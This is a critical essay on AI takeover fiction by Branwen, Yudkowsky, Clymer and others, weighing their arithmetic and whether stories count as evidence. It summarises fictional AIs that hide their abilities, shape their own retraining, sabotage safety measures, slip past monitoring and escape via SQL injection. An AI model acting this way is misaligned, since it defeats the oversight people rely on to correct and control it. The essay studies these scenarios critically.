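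LevAIthan starts up on Monday, after markets and social media have begun to behave strangely, and spends most of the day reaching a conclusion. In its summary, it tells the staff to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". The middle managers who read this have no authority to do so, so they order a second run and begin checking the first. Their caution is reasonable, because an AI that tells its overseers to stop checking and act at once is doing what a dangerous AI might do, and their procedures exist to catch it. While they check, the Clippæ send bomb threats, lawsuits and hijacked drones, and the laboratory's own fail-safes complete the attack by blowing apart its power and data connections.

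The alignment work on LevAIthan succeeds. The system finds the threat and reports it truthfully, but nobody who hears the report can act on it in time. Branwen's point seems to be that a safe system can't protect anyone from an unsafe one if it takes a day to report the threat and its owners take another day to believe it. A quicker chain of command might have saved everybody, though, and this would have been a better story about factored cognition if the managers had been allowed to act on the report.

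The reporting rules also fail because they count only the compute in a single run. In the story's past, an incident with an AI called FluttershAI seems to have taken more than 75,000 petaflop-days of compute, and the agreement that followed, the Taipei Entente, set its threshold lower, at 50,000. But the threshold leaves out everything that went into the datasets, settings and earlier models that a new run can reuse. As these accumulate, a run below the threshold can do what once took a run above it. Researchers also think the kind of self-awareness HQU develops would take a model at least a hundred times larger than the largest illegal ones. Another division of the company has found otherwise, but its paper won't come out for two years.

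The rule also changes how people behave, though not always as intended. The researcher stays under the limit because a reportable run requires a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, which would make him miss his deadline for answering the reviewer. The secret supercomputer's memory is just below the reporting requirement. Clippy passes the compute limit on Sunday without reporting anything, and when the internet shuts down on Thursday, only the companies that obey stop working. Branwen shows only those who get around the rule, and nobody in the story would know if it had prevented other disasters.

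### The numbers

Branwen does a lot of arithmetic in the story, and some of it is more careful than readers might expect from the jokes around it. Most of the figures are illustrative, and Clippy would still win if they were quite different.

| Quantity | In the story | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning after ten times more search, from 50% | "maybe" 75% | 76% |
| Clippæ's compute compared with HQU's | about 100,000 times | 107,000 times over seven days, 76,000 over five |
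| Clippæ's share of all compute spent on the largest runs | about 90% | 99.8%, with one largest run in each 18 months |
| Cost of a task after the learning effect | a fifth | 18.5% after 16 doublings, about 39% after nine |

The first row uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>), which is 0.76 for 200 points. Branwen supposes that ten times more compute adds about 200 points. A hundred times more would then add 400 points and raise the expected score to 0.91, and ten thousand times more would add 800 points and raise it to 0.99. Elo ratings describe games against an opponent, but proving a theorem or finding a flaw in a program doesn't involve one. Branwen puts "game" in quotation marks when he applies the figure to these tasks.

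Branwen says that HQU used 4,096 chips for a day, each worth at least eight ordinary devices, which makes 32,768 device-days of compute. Half a billion devices running for seven days would provide 3.5 billion device-days, about 107,000 times as much. But in the story, Clippy doesn't have its billion devices until Sunday, so five days would be more accurate. That gives about 76,000 times as much, which still loosely fits "100,000× or so".

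The 90% is harder to explain. If HQU is a hundredth of LevAIthan's size, 100,000 HQUs equal 1,000 LevAIthans. Branwen also says that the compute in the largest runs doubles every 18 months. With one such run in each period and LevAIthan, of size *L*, as the latest, humanity's total is

*L* (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2*L*.

Clippæ's share would be 1,000 out of 1,002, or 99.8%. For a 90% share, humanity would have had to spend about 111*L*, which means around 56 runs of the largest size in each period. Branwen may have been thinking of many companies and governments training at once, but he doesn't say so. If the 90% figure is a slip, it understates Clippæ's share.

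The last row uses the experience curve, which says that costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. With a 10% fall per doubling, 16 doublings leave 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or 18.5%, of the original cost. Branwen gets his 16 by comparing Clippæ with HQU. But the curve depends on everyone's combined total, and going from 2*L* to 1,002*L* takes only nine doublings, which leaves costs at 39%. If humanity accounted for 10% of the compute, the total has grown just tenfold and costs have fallen by only about 30%. The 10% share is therefore inconsistent with the 16 doublings, although nothing later in the plot depends on either.

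Branwen also says that Clippy2 is "7× smarter" (the quotation marks are his) than its predecessor because it is a thousand times larger and the logarithm of 1,000 is about 7. This is the natural logarithm. Base 10 would make Clippy2 three times smarter, and base 2 about ten times.

### How Branwen tells it

The researcher appears almost entirely in parentheses after the opening. He sleeps through the escape and his alarm. On Sunday he loses money on the cryptocurrency that Clippy has just drained, but a conference accepts a paper. By Monday he and his colleagues are doing no work because they are busy arguing online about whether the United States should intervene in Portugal. He never connects any of this with the run he started. Yudkowsky's aliens don't notice what is happening to them either, but the reader hardly sees them, whereas Branwen keeps returning to the researcher, who is vain,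 tired and quite likeable.

The machine's name changes with its view of itself. Branwen calls it HQU through the training and the first thoughts about paperclips. Just before the break-in he writes "HQU (or is it Clippy?)", and just afterward he switches to Clippy without comment. A LessWrong reader called the slow shift "delightfully chilling". It works because the narrator seems to accept HQU's conclusion just as HQU does.

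Almost every paragraph contains jokes, many of them aimed at people who spend a lot of time online. The opening quotes a badly translated video game, and a note explains that *keikaku* is Japanese for "plan". Some of the jokes make a serious point. The researcher's excuse for pressing ahead is that you do what is "technically sweet" and argue about it afterwards, which adapts a remark by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer about the hydrogen bomb.

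The jokes also make it hard to tell which parts Branwen is inventing, and he uses that uncertainty deliberately. *Clippy²* estimates that the story takes less than half an hour to read and that its links would probably take weeks. In a comment on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Branwen said he wanted readers to see the text first without links and dismiss one detail after another as technobabble, then reread it with links and find a paper behind each one. This is what he means by defamiliarizing machine learning. He suspected he was overestimating how many people would read it twice.

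Near the end, with humanity dying, the narrator assures the reader that Clippy2 doesn't really think and has no consciousness or real desires. When it plans, it "fake-plans", and when it learns, it "fake-learns". The paragraph goes through familiar criticisms of AI in an academic tone, then adds in parentheses that the deaths are real.

It is the best joke in the story, and a fair reply to people who say that a machine without feelings can't be dangerous. But Branwen includes a different kind of criticism in the same list, that such a system lacks "powerful causal models of reality". People who believe that expect the system's plans to fail, whether or not "plan" is the right word for them. A system that didn't understand cause and effect would probably be bad at taking over the world.

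## What retellings and later stories kept and changed

The details that Yudkowsky and others kept when they retold *That Alien Message* give some idea of what they thought essential, though they may have cut some details only for lack of space.

*Starwink* (Alicorn, 2019), a commissioned rewrite of Yudkowsky's story, is about 8,800 words long, more than three times the length of the original. Yudkowsky named no characters except historical ones, so Alicorn had a lot to fill in. A LessWrong reader suggested pairing *Starwink* with Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights", a similar story told from the other side's point of view.

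Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, released an animated film of *That Alien Message* on 7 September 2024, with a script that Arthur Frost heavily adapted from the original. The film is better evidence of what is essential to the story, because its script is shorter than the original and Yudkowsky reviewed it.

### The film without the apple

Frost keeps almost all of the decoding, including the 32-bit units, the students who see only 32 rows, the two leading theories and the 128 bits used to decide between them. Frost drops the average IQ of 140, the gene selection behind it and the factor of 256 by which each star brightens or dims, none of which the plot needs.

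The largest cut is the essay in the middle, including the superintelligence that watches a falling apple through a webcam. Relativity comes up only as an example of a theory that was tested years after it was proposed. Frost has old people make the argument about information while explaining the grids to children. They say that a bit can at most halve your uncertainty, that people had about sixteen million bits from the first four grids (4 × 4,194,304 = 16,777,216), and that most of the mathematics already existed. They also say that people assumed the data would follow regular patterns, which would tend to be simple. Yudkowsky had covered this assumption only through Solomonoff induction, but the inference depends on it. Without some preference for simple patterns, sixteen million bits are compatible with any prediction about the next one.

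LessWrong's old summary, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, had already reduced the claim about the apple to Galileo's account of gravity. Frost makes the claim about inference only for a civilization with decades to think. That makes his version easier to defend, but his narrator also makes a bolder claim, that four images yielded "practically the entire physics of another universe". Yudkowsky's physicists knew that their equations were incomplete, and Frost's narrator admits that a thousand years later people still don't fully understand the alien universe.

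Yudkowsky's moral in 2008 was that Einstein used data inefficiently, and he stated it before most of the takeover in the story. According to a short description, the film is about the strategic advantages a superintelligence could have even under tight constraints. The takeover has become the main point, and the physics serves to make it believable.

### What else Frost changed

Frost cuts the melting computers, which Yudkowsky had called unimportant. In the 2008 version, most of humanity is in frozen storage because every AI or nanotechnological device that people try to build melts, "so humanity waits, and sleeps". Frost keeps the frozen storage without this reason, and a LessWrong viewer asked what the storage had to do with the metaphor. Another replied that people knew the escape would take a long time and wanted everyone to live to see it. The cut also leaves unexplained why a planet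 of Einsteins never builds its own AI in a million years.

The film keeps the nanotechnology, though Frost tells it with less comedy. In the 2008 version, an alien dupe mixes vials that come in the mail, in return for the equivalent of a million dollars. In the film, a few carefully worded emails, apparently from one alien to another, are enough to get the proteins made. The dupe and the money could be dropped, but the humans have no bodies in the alien world and still need something there that does what they want. Tiny self-replicating machines fill that role.

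Frost also states the motive more plainly than Yudkowsky did. His narrator says the aliens could shut everyone down on purpose and that people are in danger as long as they stay in the simulation. Frost invites viewers to imagine themselves as the humans just before his narrator starts saying "we". Yudkowsky switches to "we" without warning, which is more effective.

The film's clock runs about twenty times slower than the original's. After a million years of work, the humans have received the equivalent of 167 minutes of video. At one frame every ten years, that is 100,000 frames, and

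100,000 / (167 × 60) ≈ 10 frames per second.

An alien second therefore lasts about a century on Earth, so humans think about three billion times faster than the aliens, instead of sixty billion. (Yudkowsky's figures imply an alien camera taking about 190 frames a second.) The plot is the same at either speed. Frost's one slip is to describe the last three alien days, while the proteins are being made, as "lifetimes" on Earth. By his own figures, they would take 26 million years.

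### A bad analogy?

When Frost's script appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader called it a fun story and a "really bad analogy for AI risk". The reader argued that the humans in the story can compute with a whole universe and run real experiments in it, whereas an AI has only the computers that people give it. Until an AI has taken over part of the world, humanity as a whole will usually have more computing power. The aliens are also meeting their first simulated civilization, while the developers of a dangerous AI will already have dealt with many weaker AIs. In the reader's version, the aliens replace their first message, "rock", with a warning that the last people they contacted misused the internet and that they will delete this universe if anyone tries it again.

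Another reader agreed that the analogy was poor, but thought it helped show why a very superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous. This defence is reasonable, but it assumes the AI is already very superhuman. The first reader was asking how an AI would get that far ahead when it had limited computing power and its makers were experienced.

### Sable's night of thinking

Yudkowsky later published a takeover story that covers both points. The story, about an AI called Sable, is the second of three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

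A company called Galvanic trains Sable by a method that nobody has used before. Sable has a long-term memory and does most of its reasoning in lists of 16,384 numbers, called vectors, instead of words. It also performs better the more machines it runs on, which Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law". Galvanic gives it a large set of mathematics problems and runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. At a hundred vectors a second on each chip, Sable gets through

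100 × 200,000 × 57,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10<sup>12</sup> vectors.

Yudkowsky and Soares count a vector as one word. They calculate that a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to think a trillion of them, and longer if a vector holds more meaning than a word. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of those years come from adding up the work of 200,000 chips. The person thinks about 3.3 words a second, so each chip is only thirty times faster, and its sixteen hours equal a month of human thinking. On those figures, Sable's night resembles 200,000 people working for a month each rather than one mind thinking for fourteen thousand years.

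The parallel scaling law closes that gap. Yudkowsky and Soares say Sable is more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn than 200,000 people talking to each other. The number of chips could therefore vary within reason, but the story depends on the sharing.

Galvanic trains its models not to escape, using half a dozen tricks that worked on earlier models. During the run, Sable thinks so much about how to think that it ends up using different concepts, and the trick that should set off an alarm fails. The forum reader expected experience with weaker AIs to make people more careful. It does make Galvanic more careful, but it also makes the company confident in safeguards that it has tested only on those weaker AIs.

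Sable knows that Galvanic will adjust its weights the next day based on its answers. So while it solves a few of the problems, it repeats thoughts it wants future copies to have, and the training strengthens those thoughts along with the useful ones. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and replace the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, with ones they have chosen. Sable also builds narrow, obedient versions of itself, including one for biomedicine, and a pandemic comes in several waves.

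### Sable without the breakthroughs

AI in Context, a video project of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute video that also had to explain the book's arguments. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, lists the main changes and explains that they were made to keep the plot simple and to make Sable more like current systems. In the video, Sable reasons in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. It runs as many separate copies instead of one unified mind, and it retrains its own weights directly. The video omits the long-term memory, the parallel scaling law and the Riemann hypothesis.

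AI in Context says the changes are not a criticism of the book's realism. They are meant to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario, without a major breakthrough in how AI systems are built. Branwen had worked under a similar limit in 2022.

Two of the cuts affect more than the setting. Without the parallel scaling law, Sable is back to something like 200,000 people with a month each, unless its copies have another good way to pool what they learn. If Sable reasons in words, it leaves a record that Galvanic's staff could read, so something else has to stop them from reading or understanding it. A plot can solve both problems in other ways, but the new version then depends on those solutions. The retelling is good evidence that AI in Context considered the breakthroughs illustrative, but it doesn't show whether a real AI could manage without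 them.

### What the Sable story is for

Yudkowsky and Soares don't present the story as a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that each choice in a plot may seem plausible by itself, but the whole path soon becomes very unlikely. If ten independent choices are each 80% likely, all ten happen only about 11% of the time.

*Why did you pick this setup?* gives a blunter answer, "because it's plausible and easy to write". The story is set close to the present because a later date would have meant inventing more technology. The piece also says to expect a real future full of strange details that readers wouldn't believe in a story, and it calls the story's version "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

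They wanted the story to tie together the abstract arguments of the book's first part, since some people find a danger more real once they can picture it. They also wanted to show that many routes lead to the same end, which is hard to do with a single story. They say ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, but they had no time or space to write them. Instead they give Sable several options at various points and list a few other ways the story could begin. In one, there is no breakthrough. AI spreads through the economy, people patch each problem as it appears, and on an ordinary day the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they act together.

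On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they made the fictional AI company Galvanic fairly careful so that its AI, Sable, would face a challenge. Galvanic is still not careful enough, they say, partly because that is realistic. They also meant Sable's expansion to be especially slow and easy to follow compared with other plausible scenarios.

Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, objects to the whole approach. Mechanize is a company that wants to automate work with AI, so it has a stake in the argument. The three writers had expected a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence. They found vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables, and one whole part about Sable, and they complain that an extended metaphor is hard to reply to. 80,000 Hours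 includes the essay in the list of critiques it gives to viewers of its video *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*

Yudkowsky and Soares say on their website that their case rests on the arguments in Part I, not on the details of the story. This is a fair answer to someone who attacks one implausible step in Sable's plan, but a weaker one to Mechanize, which says in its essay that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is itself a story. Their answer also means that no flaw in the Sable story can count against the book, which is close to the charge in the essay's title.

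But they do say where they think the disagreement lies. They invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well, and say that such stories usually make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Someone who thinks that alignment may be fairly easy, or that a clever AI may have trouble getting power, disagrees with Part I. The Sable story gives that person no new reason to change their mind, because it assumes that alignment is hard and that a clever AI can get power.

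### Two years instead of a night

Other alignment fiction has moved away from sudden takeovers. In "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), an AI from a My Little Pony game persuades people to upload their minds. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has written several short stories, including "Tinker". *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) keeps the takeover but slows it down.

U3, the AI in Clymer's story, develops from early-2025 models that can operate a computer, through training in which AI helps improve itself. It soon automates research at the company that made it. People raise concerns about its goals and about reasoning they can't interpret, but companies and countries do little about them because they are competing with each other. U3 appears cooperative while it gains control of the company's computers, sabotages the safety measures and spreads to rival nations and to networks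 that no government runs.

U3 then uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, and releases engineered diseases. Some of these are "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. With human recruits and industrial bases it prepared in secret, U3 outpaces what remains of the world's governments. Humanity does not go completely extinct, because U3 keeps the few survivors in places it manages.

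A slower takeover gives people more chances to notice. Branwen's researcher can sleep through the decisive hours, but Clymer's story lasts two years, so some people are bound to become suspicious, and he has to explain why they don't stop U3. His explanation is competition among rival companies and governments. The plot depends on it, because if they could agree to pause, U3 would have to act before it was ready or wait while people examined it.

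The war is the weakest step. U3 depends on data centres and power stations, which are obvious targets, and a conventional war between major powers could turn nuclear. The hidden bases would give U3 some protection, but an AI that already controlled so much would be taking a large risk.

The two years in Clymer's story run from early 2025 to early 2027. If nothing like his plot has happened by then, his starting date will have been wrong. But the title is about how long a takeover might take, and the two years could start later.

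### From nanomachines to disease

Both stories from 2025 use disease, whereas Yudkowsky in 2008 and Branwen in 2022 used nanomachines. Disease is more believable because everyone has seen it spread, but it does less for the AI. A pathogen can kill the people who run the power stations but can't replace them, so Clymer also needs factories and human recruits. In *That Alien Message*, the first machines build better ones, and Yudkowsky needs nothing else. Another technology could replace the nanomachines, but it would have to let the AI build things as well as destroy them.

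Yudkowsky and Soares make the supporting argument for their story in the rest of their book and on its website, while Branwen uses links and *That Alien Message* includes an essay within the story.

| Story | Form and length | Whom it follows | Time to takeover | Physical means | What the author disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *That Alien Message* (2008) | Short story, about 2,500 words | Simulated humans in the position of an AI | Three alien days, or half a billion years on Earth | Nanomachines made from proteins | Any importance in the melting computers |
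| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) | Web story, under half an hour to read | HQU, later Clippy, and the researcher who trained it | Within a month, mostly in the first week | Drones, missiles and nanomachines | Knowing which change made HQU so capable |
| Frost's film (2024) | Script of about 2,000 words | Simulated humans in the position of an AI | Nearly three alien hours, then three alien days | Self-replicating machines made from proteins | That people came close to the limit on inference |
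| Clymer (2025) | Story posted on LessWrong | U3 and the company that made it | About two years | War, engineered diseases and hidden industrial bases | Certainty, with "might" in the title |
| Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | One of a book's three parts | Sable and Galvanic | Sixteen hours of thinking, then a slower expansion | A pandemic in several waves | Predicting the route to extinction |

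## Whether a story can be evidence

Yudkowsky objected to arguing from fiction long before Mechanize did. He wrote two essays on the subject in September and October 2007, several months before *That Alien Message*, and they contain most of the case against his own stories.

### Yudkowsky's case against fiction

When Yudkowsky tried to talk about advanced AI, people kept bringing up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he says they treated the films' events as history from another planet much like Earth and asked whether the same would happen here, though hardly any of them believed the films were prophecies.

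Yudkowsky once did this himself. Someone had argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't expect brain implants to make people much cleverer, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in one of his novels, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized that Tunç never had any. The character shows only that Vinge chose to write him that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected. *Truth from fiction* (2010) applies the same reasoning to *The Great Gatsby*. The novel is evidence that Fitzgerald thought the American dream was hollow, but his opinion deserves no more weight than if anyone else had stated it directly.

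Bayes's rule leads to the same conclusion. Branwen could have written HQU's escape just as easily in a world where AI takeovers were almost impossible, so the escape is almost no evidence of how often takeovers would happen. Branwen's opinion might be a little evidence, but he doesn't give a probability.

Yudkowsky also complains that an author can't write "I don't know". In his parody, the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A real author has to settle on one weapon, and on thousands of other details. Yudkowsky puts the plot of *The Matrix* at about 100 bits, which makes it one possibility among 2<sup>100</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup>. Someone would need about 98 bits of evidence to get it onto a shortlist of four. Starting a discussion with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" or "Will it be like Clippy?" skips the work of gathering that evidence.

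He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said that films almost never show humanity suddenly going extinct because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Branwen's Clippy story does show this, and makes it funny, so it at least avoids Hollywood's bias towards endings in which people survive. But an author who wants to warn people has a reason to choose a bad ending.

### Ten steps and ten routes

The subject of *Burdensome Details* (2007) is a rule of probability that stories make easy to forget. The chance that A and B both happen can't be higher than the chance that A happens:

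P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

Each detail an author adds therefore makes the whole story less likely, or at best equally likely. Added detail can still make a story feel more likely. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which people rated a detailed scenario as more likely than one of its parts. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) disputes that this is usually a mistake.

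Yudkowsky suggests adding up the "absurdity" of a story's details, which he measures by the logarithm of their probabilities. In the example he and Soares later gave for the Sable story, each of ten choices is 80% likely. Each choice has 0.32 bits of absurdity, so all ten have 3.2 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 2<sup>−3.2</sup>, or about 11%. The choices don't have to be independent if the 80% is the probability of each one given the earlier ones.

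But 11% is the chance of one particular route. Suppose there are ten such routes, and whether one works has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.107)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 68%.

A single story shows the reader the 11% route and leaves out the other nine. A sceptic can question its steps until its probability is almost zero and still learn little about whether an AI could take over in some other way.

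The 68% is also disputable, because real routes probably wouldn't be independent. Every route in these stories needs an AI that has aims in conflict with people's and that nobody stops in time. The table shows how the 68% changes if the ten routes share some steps, with every step still at 80% and the rest of each route independent.

| Steps that all ten routes share | Chance that at least one route works |
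|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Two | 54% |
| Five | 32% |
| Eight | 17% |
| All ten | 11% |

The five shared steps have a 33% chance of all happening, so even a million routes couldn't raise the total chance above that. If a sceptic gives one shared step, such as an AI having goals that lead it to want control, a 5% chance, the total stays below 5% however many routes there are. Yudkowsky and Soares said that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one. That is true for a reader who doubts a particular route, but someone who doubts a step that all the stories assume has no reason to be convinced by more of them. Routes can also affect one another, since a failed takeover might put people on their guard or teach the next AI what to avoid.

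The conjunction rule counts less against a story's details when they are only illustrative. A short Alignment Forum entry, also called *Burdensome details*, points out that you can add up the probabilities of all the possibilities for any detail about which you make no claim. The chance that Clippy gets money is the total for all the ways it could do so, including a flaw in a cryptocurrency. Yudkowsky asks a futurist who predicts a nanotechnological war started by China how he knows it will be China. Branwen doesn't need to answer the same question about the people arguing about Portugal in his story, because he isn't predicting that they will.

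Branwen does some of this summing in the story. He gives six possible reasons for HQU's leap, the last being that it got lucky in many small ways. If each reason had an independent one-in-five chance of being true, at least one would be true 74% of the time. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the example shows why listing several possible reasons can legitimately make a step more believable. Few other steps in the story come with such a list.

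### Learning from things that never happened

The philosopher Gregory Currie points out in *The Moral Psychology of Fiction* that most fiction is false and readers know it. They therefore can't be learning from it simply by believing it. Thought experiments in science raise the same puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) defines them as devices of the imagination for investigating the nature of things, and adds that people mostly present them as narratives.

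Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies is a good example. Aristotle's followers held that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. By their theory, the light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Galileo could show that the theory made contradictory predictions without dropping any stones.

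The philosopher John Norton thinks a thought experiment like this is just an argument with picturesque details that you could remove without losing anything. Tamar Gendler disagrees. An Aristotelian could escape the contradiction, for example by denying that two stones tied together count as a single body, and she thinks imagining the stones is what makes such escapes look hopeless. Meynell (2014), in *Imagination and insight*, goes further and says thought experiments have more in common with literary fiction than with arguments.

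Galileo used his example of the stones to derive a contradiction from his opponents' own theory, whereas Yudkowsky in *That Alien Message* and Branwen in the Clippy story derive a catastrophe from assumptions that their opponents may not share.

Catherine Elgin, another philosopher, is more generous. She compares works of art to samples, which draw attention to some of their own features. A paint card shows a colour, and it doesn't matter that the card is much smaller than the wall. By the same reasoning, a story can be wrong about nearly everything and still show one relation correctly, such as how little a jailer's strength helps if the prisoner thinks much faster. But a paint card is useful only because someone matched it to the paint. Likewise, a reader needs some reason from outside the story to think that it matches the world in that respect.

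A story can also help a reader think of a possibility for the first time. Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, replied to Yudkowsky that fiction can provide insight even if it provides little evidence. People can use such insight because, unlike a perfect reasoner who would already have considered every hypothesis, they have limited time and imagination and miss some.

A commenter on *Burdensome Details* showed how a detail can help someone with limited computing power. He first claimed that a certain 180-digit number had a factor beginning with 2, and then said what the factor was. Checking the first claim alone could take years of computing, but anyone with the factor can do the division in seconds. The second claim is more specific, but it gives the reader good reason to be more confident in the first. This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the first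 claim's probability also rises and is still at least as high as the second's. A takeover story could work like this if readers could check its steps as easily as they can divide. Branwen's links are an attempt at that, though LessWrong readers disputed some of them.

Jerome Stolnitz, a well-known sceptic about learning from literature, argued in 1992 that the lessons are trivial. He summarised *Pride and Prejudice* as saying that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart. A lesson that keeps the particulars is about people who don't exist, and without them it is something readers already knew. "Don't ignore a prisoner who is cleverer than you" would be a similarly banal summary of *That Alien Message*. The technical claims in both stories are not banal, but readers have to consult mathematics or research papers to find out whether they are true.

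Martha Nussbaum is more hopeful about novels. According to *Value of fiction* (2009), she thinks they are uniquely suited to showing that there are many different values. Her view doesn't help much with these stories, because *That Alien Message* has no individual characters and HQU values only one thing.

*Fiction and Thought Experiment* (2016) turns these doubts into a dilemma. If fiction contributes nothing distinctive, other ways of thinking can replace it. If it does, nothing guarantees that it will respect the standards of science and philosophy, or even basic logic. This criticism is fair to some passages in the two stories but not to others.

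### An escape that someone can describe

HQU's escape is a fair answer to the objection that nobody can say how a program would get out of a computer, though it doesn't show how the program would then take over. HQU already has live internet access. It recognizes a badly written web form and enters a command where the form expects ordinary data. The site's database runs the command (an SQL injection), and HQU uses its new access to copy itself out.

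That short account answers the objection almost as well as Branwen's story does, so the story isn't strictly necessary. It helps mainly by making somebody work out the order of events.

Branwen is much less helpful on the second half of the objection. He writes a few sentences about nanomachines running tiny neural networks, and by "1 Month" the Clippæ already know what to do. It doesn't feel hard to them, "just obvious". It may feel that way to a superintelligence, but this doesn't answer a sceptic who doubts that anyone could describe the final step.

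### A small bump on a graph

A story can also show that assumptions which seem to conflict can all be true. The Clippy story shows how an AI's abilities could leap while its developers were measuring them. Nobody is watching when the leap happens, which looks contrived, but MoogleBook's averaged graphs would have hidden it anyway. If HQU went from half marks to full marks on ten of 1,000 tasks, its overall average would rise by half a percentage point, which is easy to miss among the usual ups and downs.

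The sleeping researcher is therefore only an illustration at this point. The argument depends on the averaging, which would work just as well as plain arithmetic. The story's advantage is that an essayist might never have asked what the leap would look like on a screen.

Readers still have to check whether the assumptions fit. Yudkowsky argued in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009) that fiction makes bad reasoning easier to spot. He says anyone can write "slavery is good for the slave", but it is much harder to write a believable story in which that is true. This is plausible for stories about how people treat each other, since most readers can tell when a character's behaviour is unrealistic, but far fewer can tell when a neural network's is. For example, an infinite reward would undermine Clippy's motive for guarding its computers forever, but the story reads smoothly until someone points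 this out.

### Pretending to be stupid

The humans in *That Alien Message* agree that they have "got to pretend to be stupid", and most readers go along with this before they realize they are approving of an AI's deception. The prophet Nathan similarly told King David about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb, and revealed that the story was about David only after David had condemned the rich man.

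Here a story does produce an observation of the real world, because the reader's reaction is real. Someone who approves of the humans' lie has learned that a decent person can see good reason to deceive powerful captors. An essay could say that an AI with goals might have a reason to hide its abilities, and the reader could agree and then forget it. Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* between adding a proposition to your beliefs and feeling yourself in someone else's shoes. A much shorter version might work just as well ("Suppose slow, foolish strangers could switch you off. Would you tell them how clever you were?"), though it is also a story.

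In an exchange with Yudkowsky about a different story, Robin Hanson said that a good writer can influence people's moral beliefs by choosing which dilemmas they consider and in what order, and that he would rather read explicit arguments. Yudkowsky said he had published the explicit arguments first. Hanson replied that this was no reason for readers to be less wary.

Retelling *That Alien Message* from the captors' side shows what Hanson was worried about. A program in a laboratory pretends to be slow, wins its keepers' trust, breaks into their computers and tricks one of them into building its machines. Most readers would want to switch the program off, even though the events are the same and they sympathized with the captives in the original. The prediction holds from either viewpoint, as long as the captive has something to lose.

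### Half a billion years

Stories may also convey a scale that figures don't. The ratio of sixty billion to one in *That Alien Message* is hard to picture, but Yudkowsky turns it into a hundred million people who take turns on the crew, grow old and go into frozen storage before anyone can start on plans made ages earlier.

But this is one of the least story-like passages he wrote. None of the hundred million has a name or a line of dialogue, and most of the effect comes from comparing two durations. A plain statement could do the same by saying that one alien second lasts about 1,900 years on Earth, roughly the time since Trajan became emperor. Near the end, Branwen tries to convey scale with a sentence full of thousands of thousands, but it mostly fails to make the scale clear.

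Yudkowsky knows that large numbers are hard to convey in fiction. In a debate over whether it would be worse to torture one person or to put dust specks in an unimaginably large number of eyes, somebody posted a short story about the torture victim. Yudkowsky thought the right reply was an equally large number of stories about dust specks. He tried to send the mailing list about a thousand lines reading "DUST SPECK", but the software blocked it.

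A story can convey a scale well, but it can't show that the scale is right. Yudkowsky simply chose the figures of three days and half a billion years.

### Everyone who fails to notice

Meynell recommends examining what determines the content of an imagined world, including the conventions behind it. One convention of takeover stories is that the plot has to continue. In Branwen's story, if MoogleBook's researcher had woken up and checked his logs properly, the training run would have been cancelled and the takeover plot would have ended.

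Clippy narrowly escapes exposure at least four times in its first few days, by MoogleBook's alarms, an audit that nobody carries out, the owner of the first outside computer and the sales staff on its video calls. If each had an independent, even chance of exposing Clippy, it would get past all four about 6% of the time. If people in Branwen's future are generally careless, the failures to catch it are correlated and its chances are much better. This is the problem of independence again, and readers can't tell from the story which assumption is right.

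Clippy is even luckier with its own errors. Its biggest mistake, the decision to hurry, does it no harm. An attacker with a 95% chance of getting each of twenty moves right has only about a 36% chance of getting them all right. Such an attacker might recover from some of its errors, but Clippy hardly ever has to.

Branwen's best defence is his long list of things people are supposed to do but don't. Much of it comes from real life, including the nuclear passwords of "00000000" and a military alert set off by a bear. The list is evidence that people who handle dangerous technology make absurd mistakes, but Branwen selected them from many decades, and none of the false alarms led to a nuclear war. A fair estimate would also have to count the times when somebody noticed the problem.

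### Likelihood and timing

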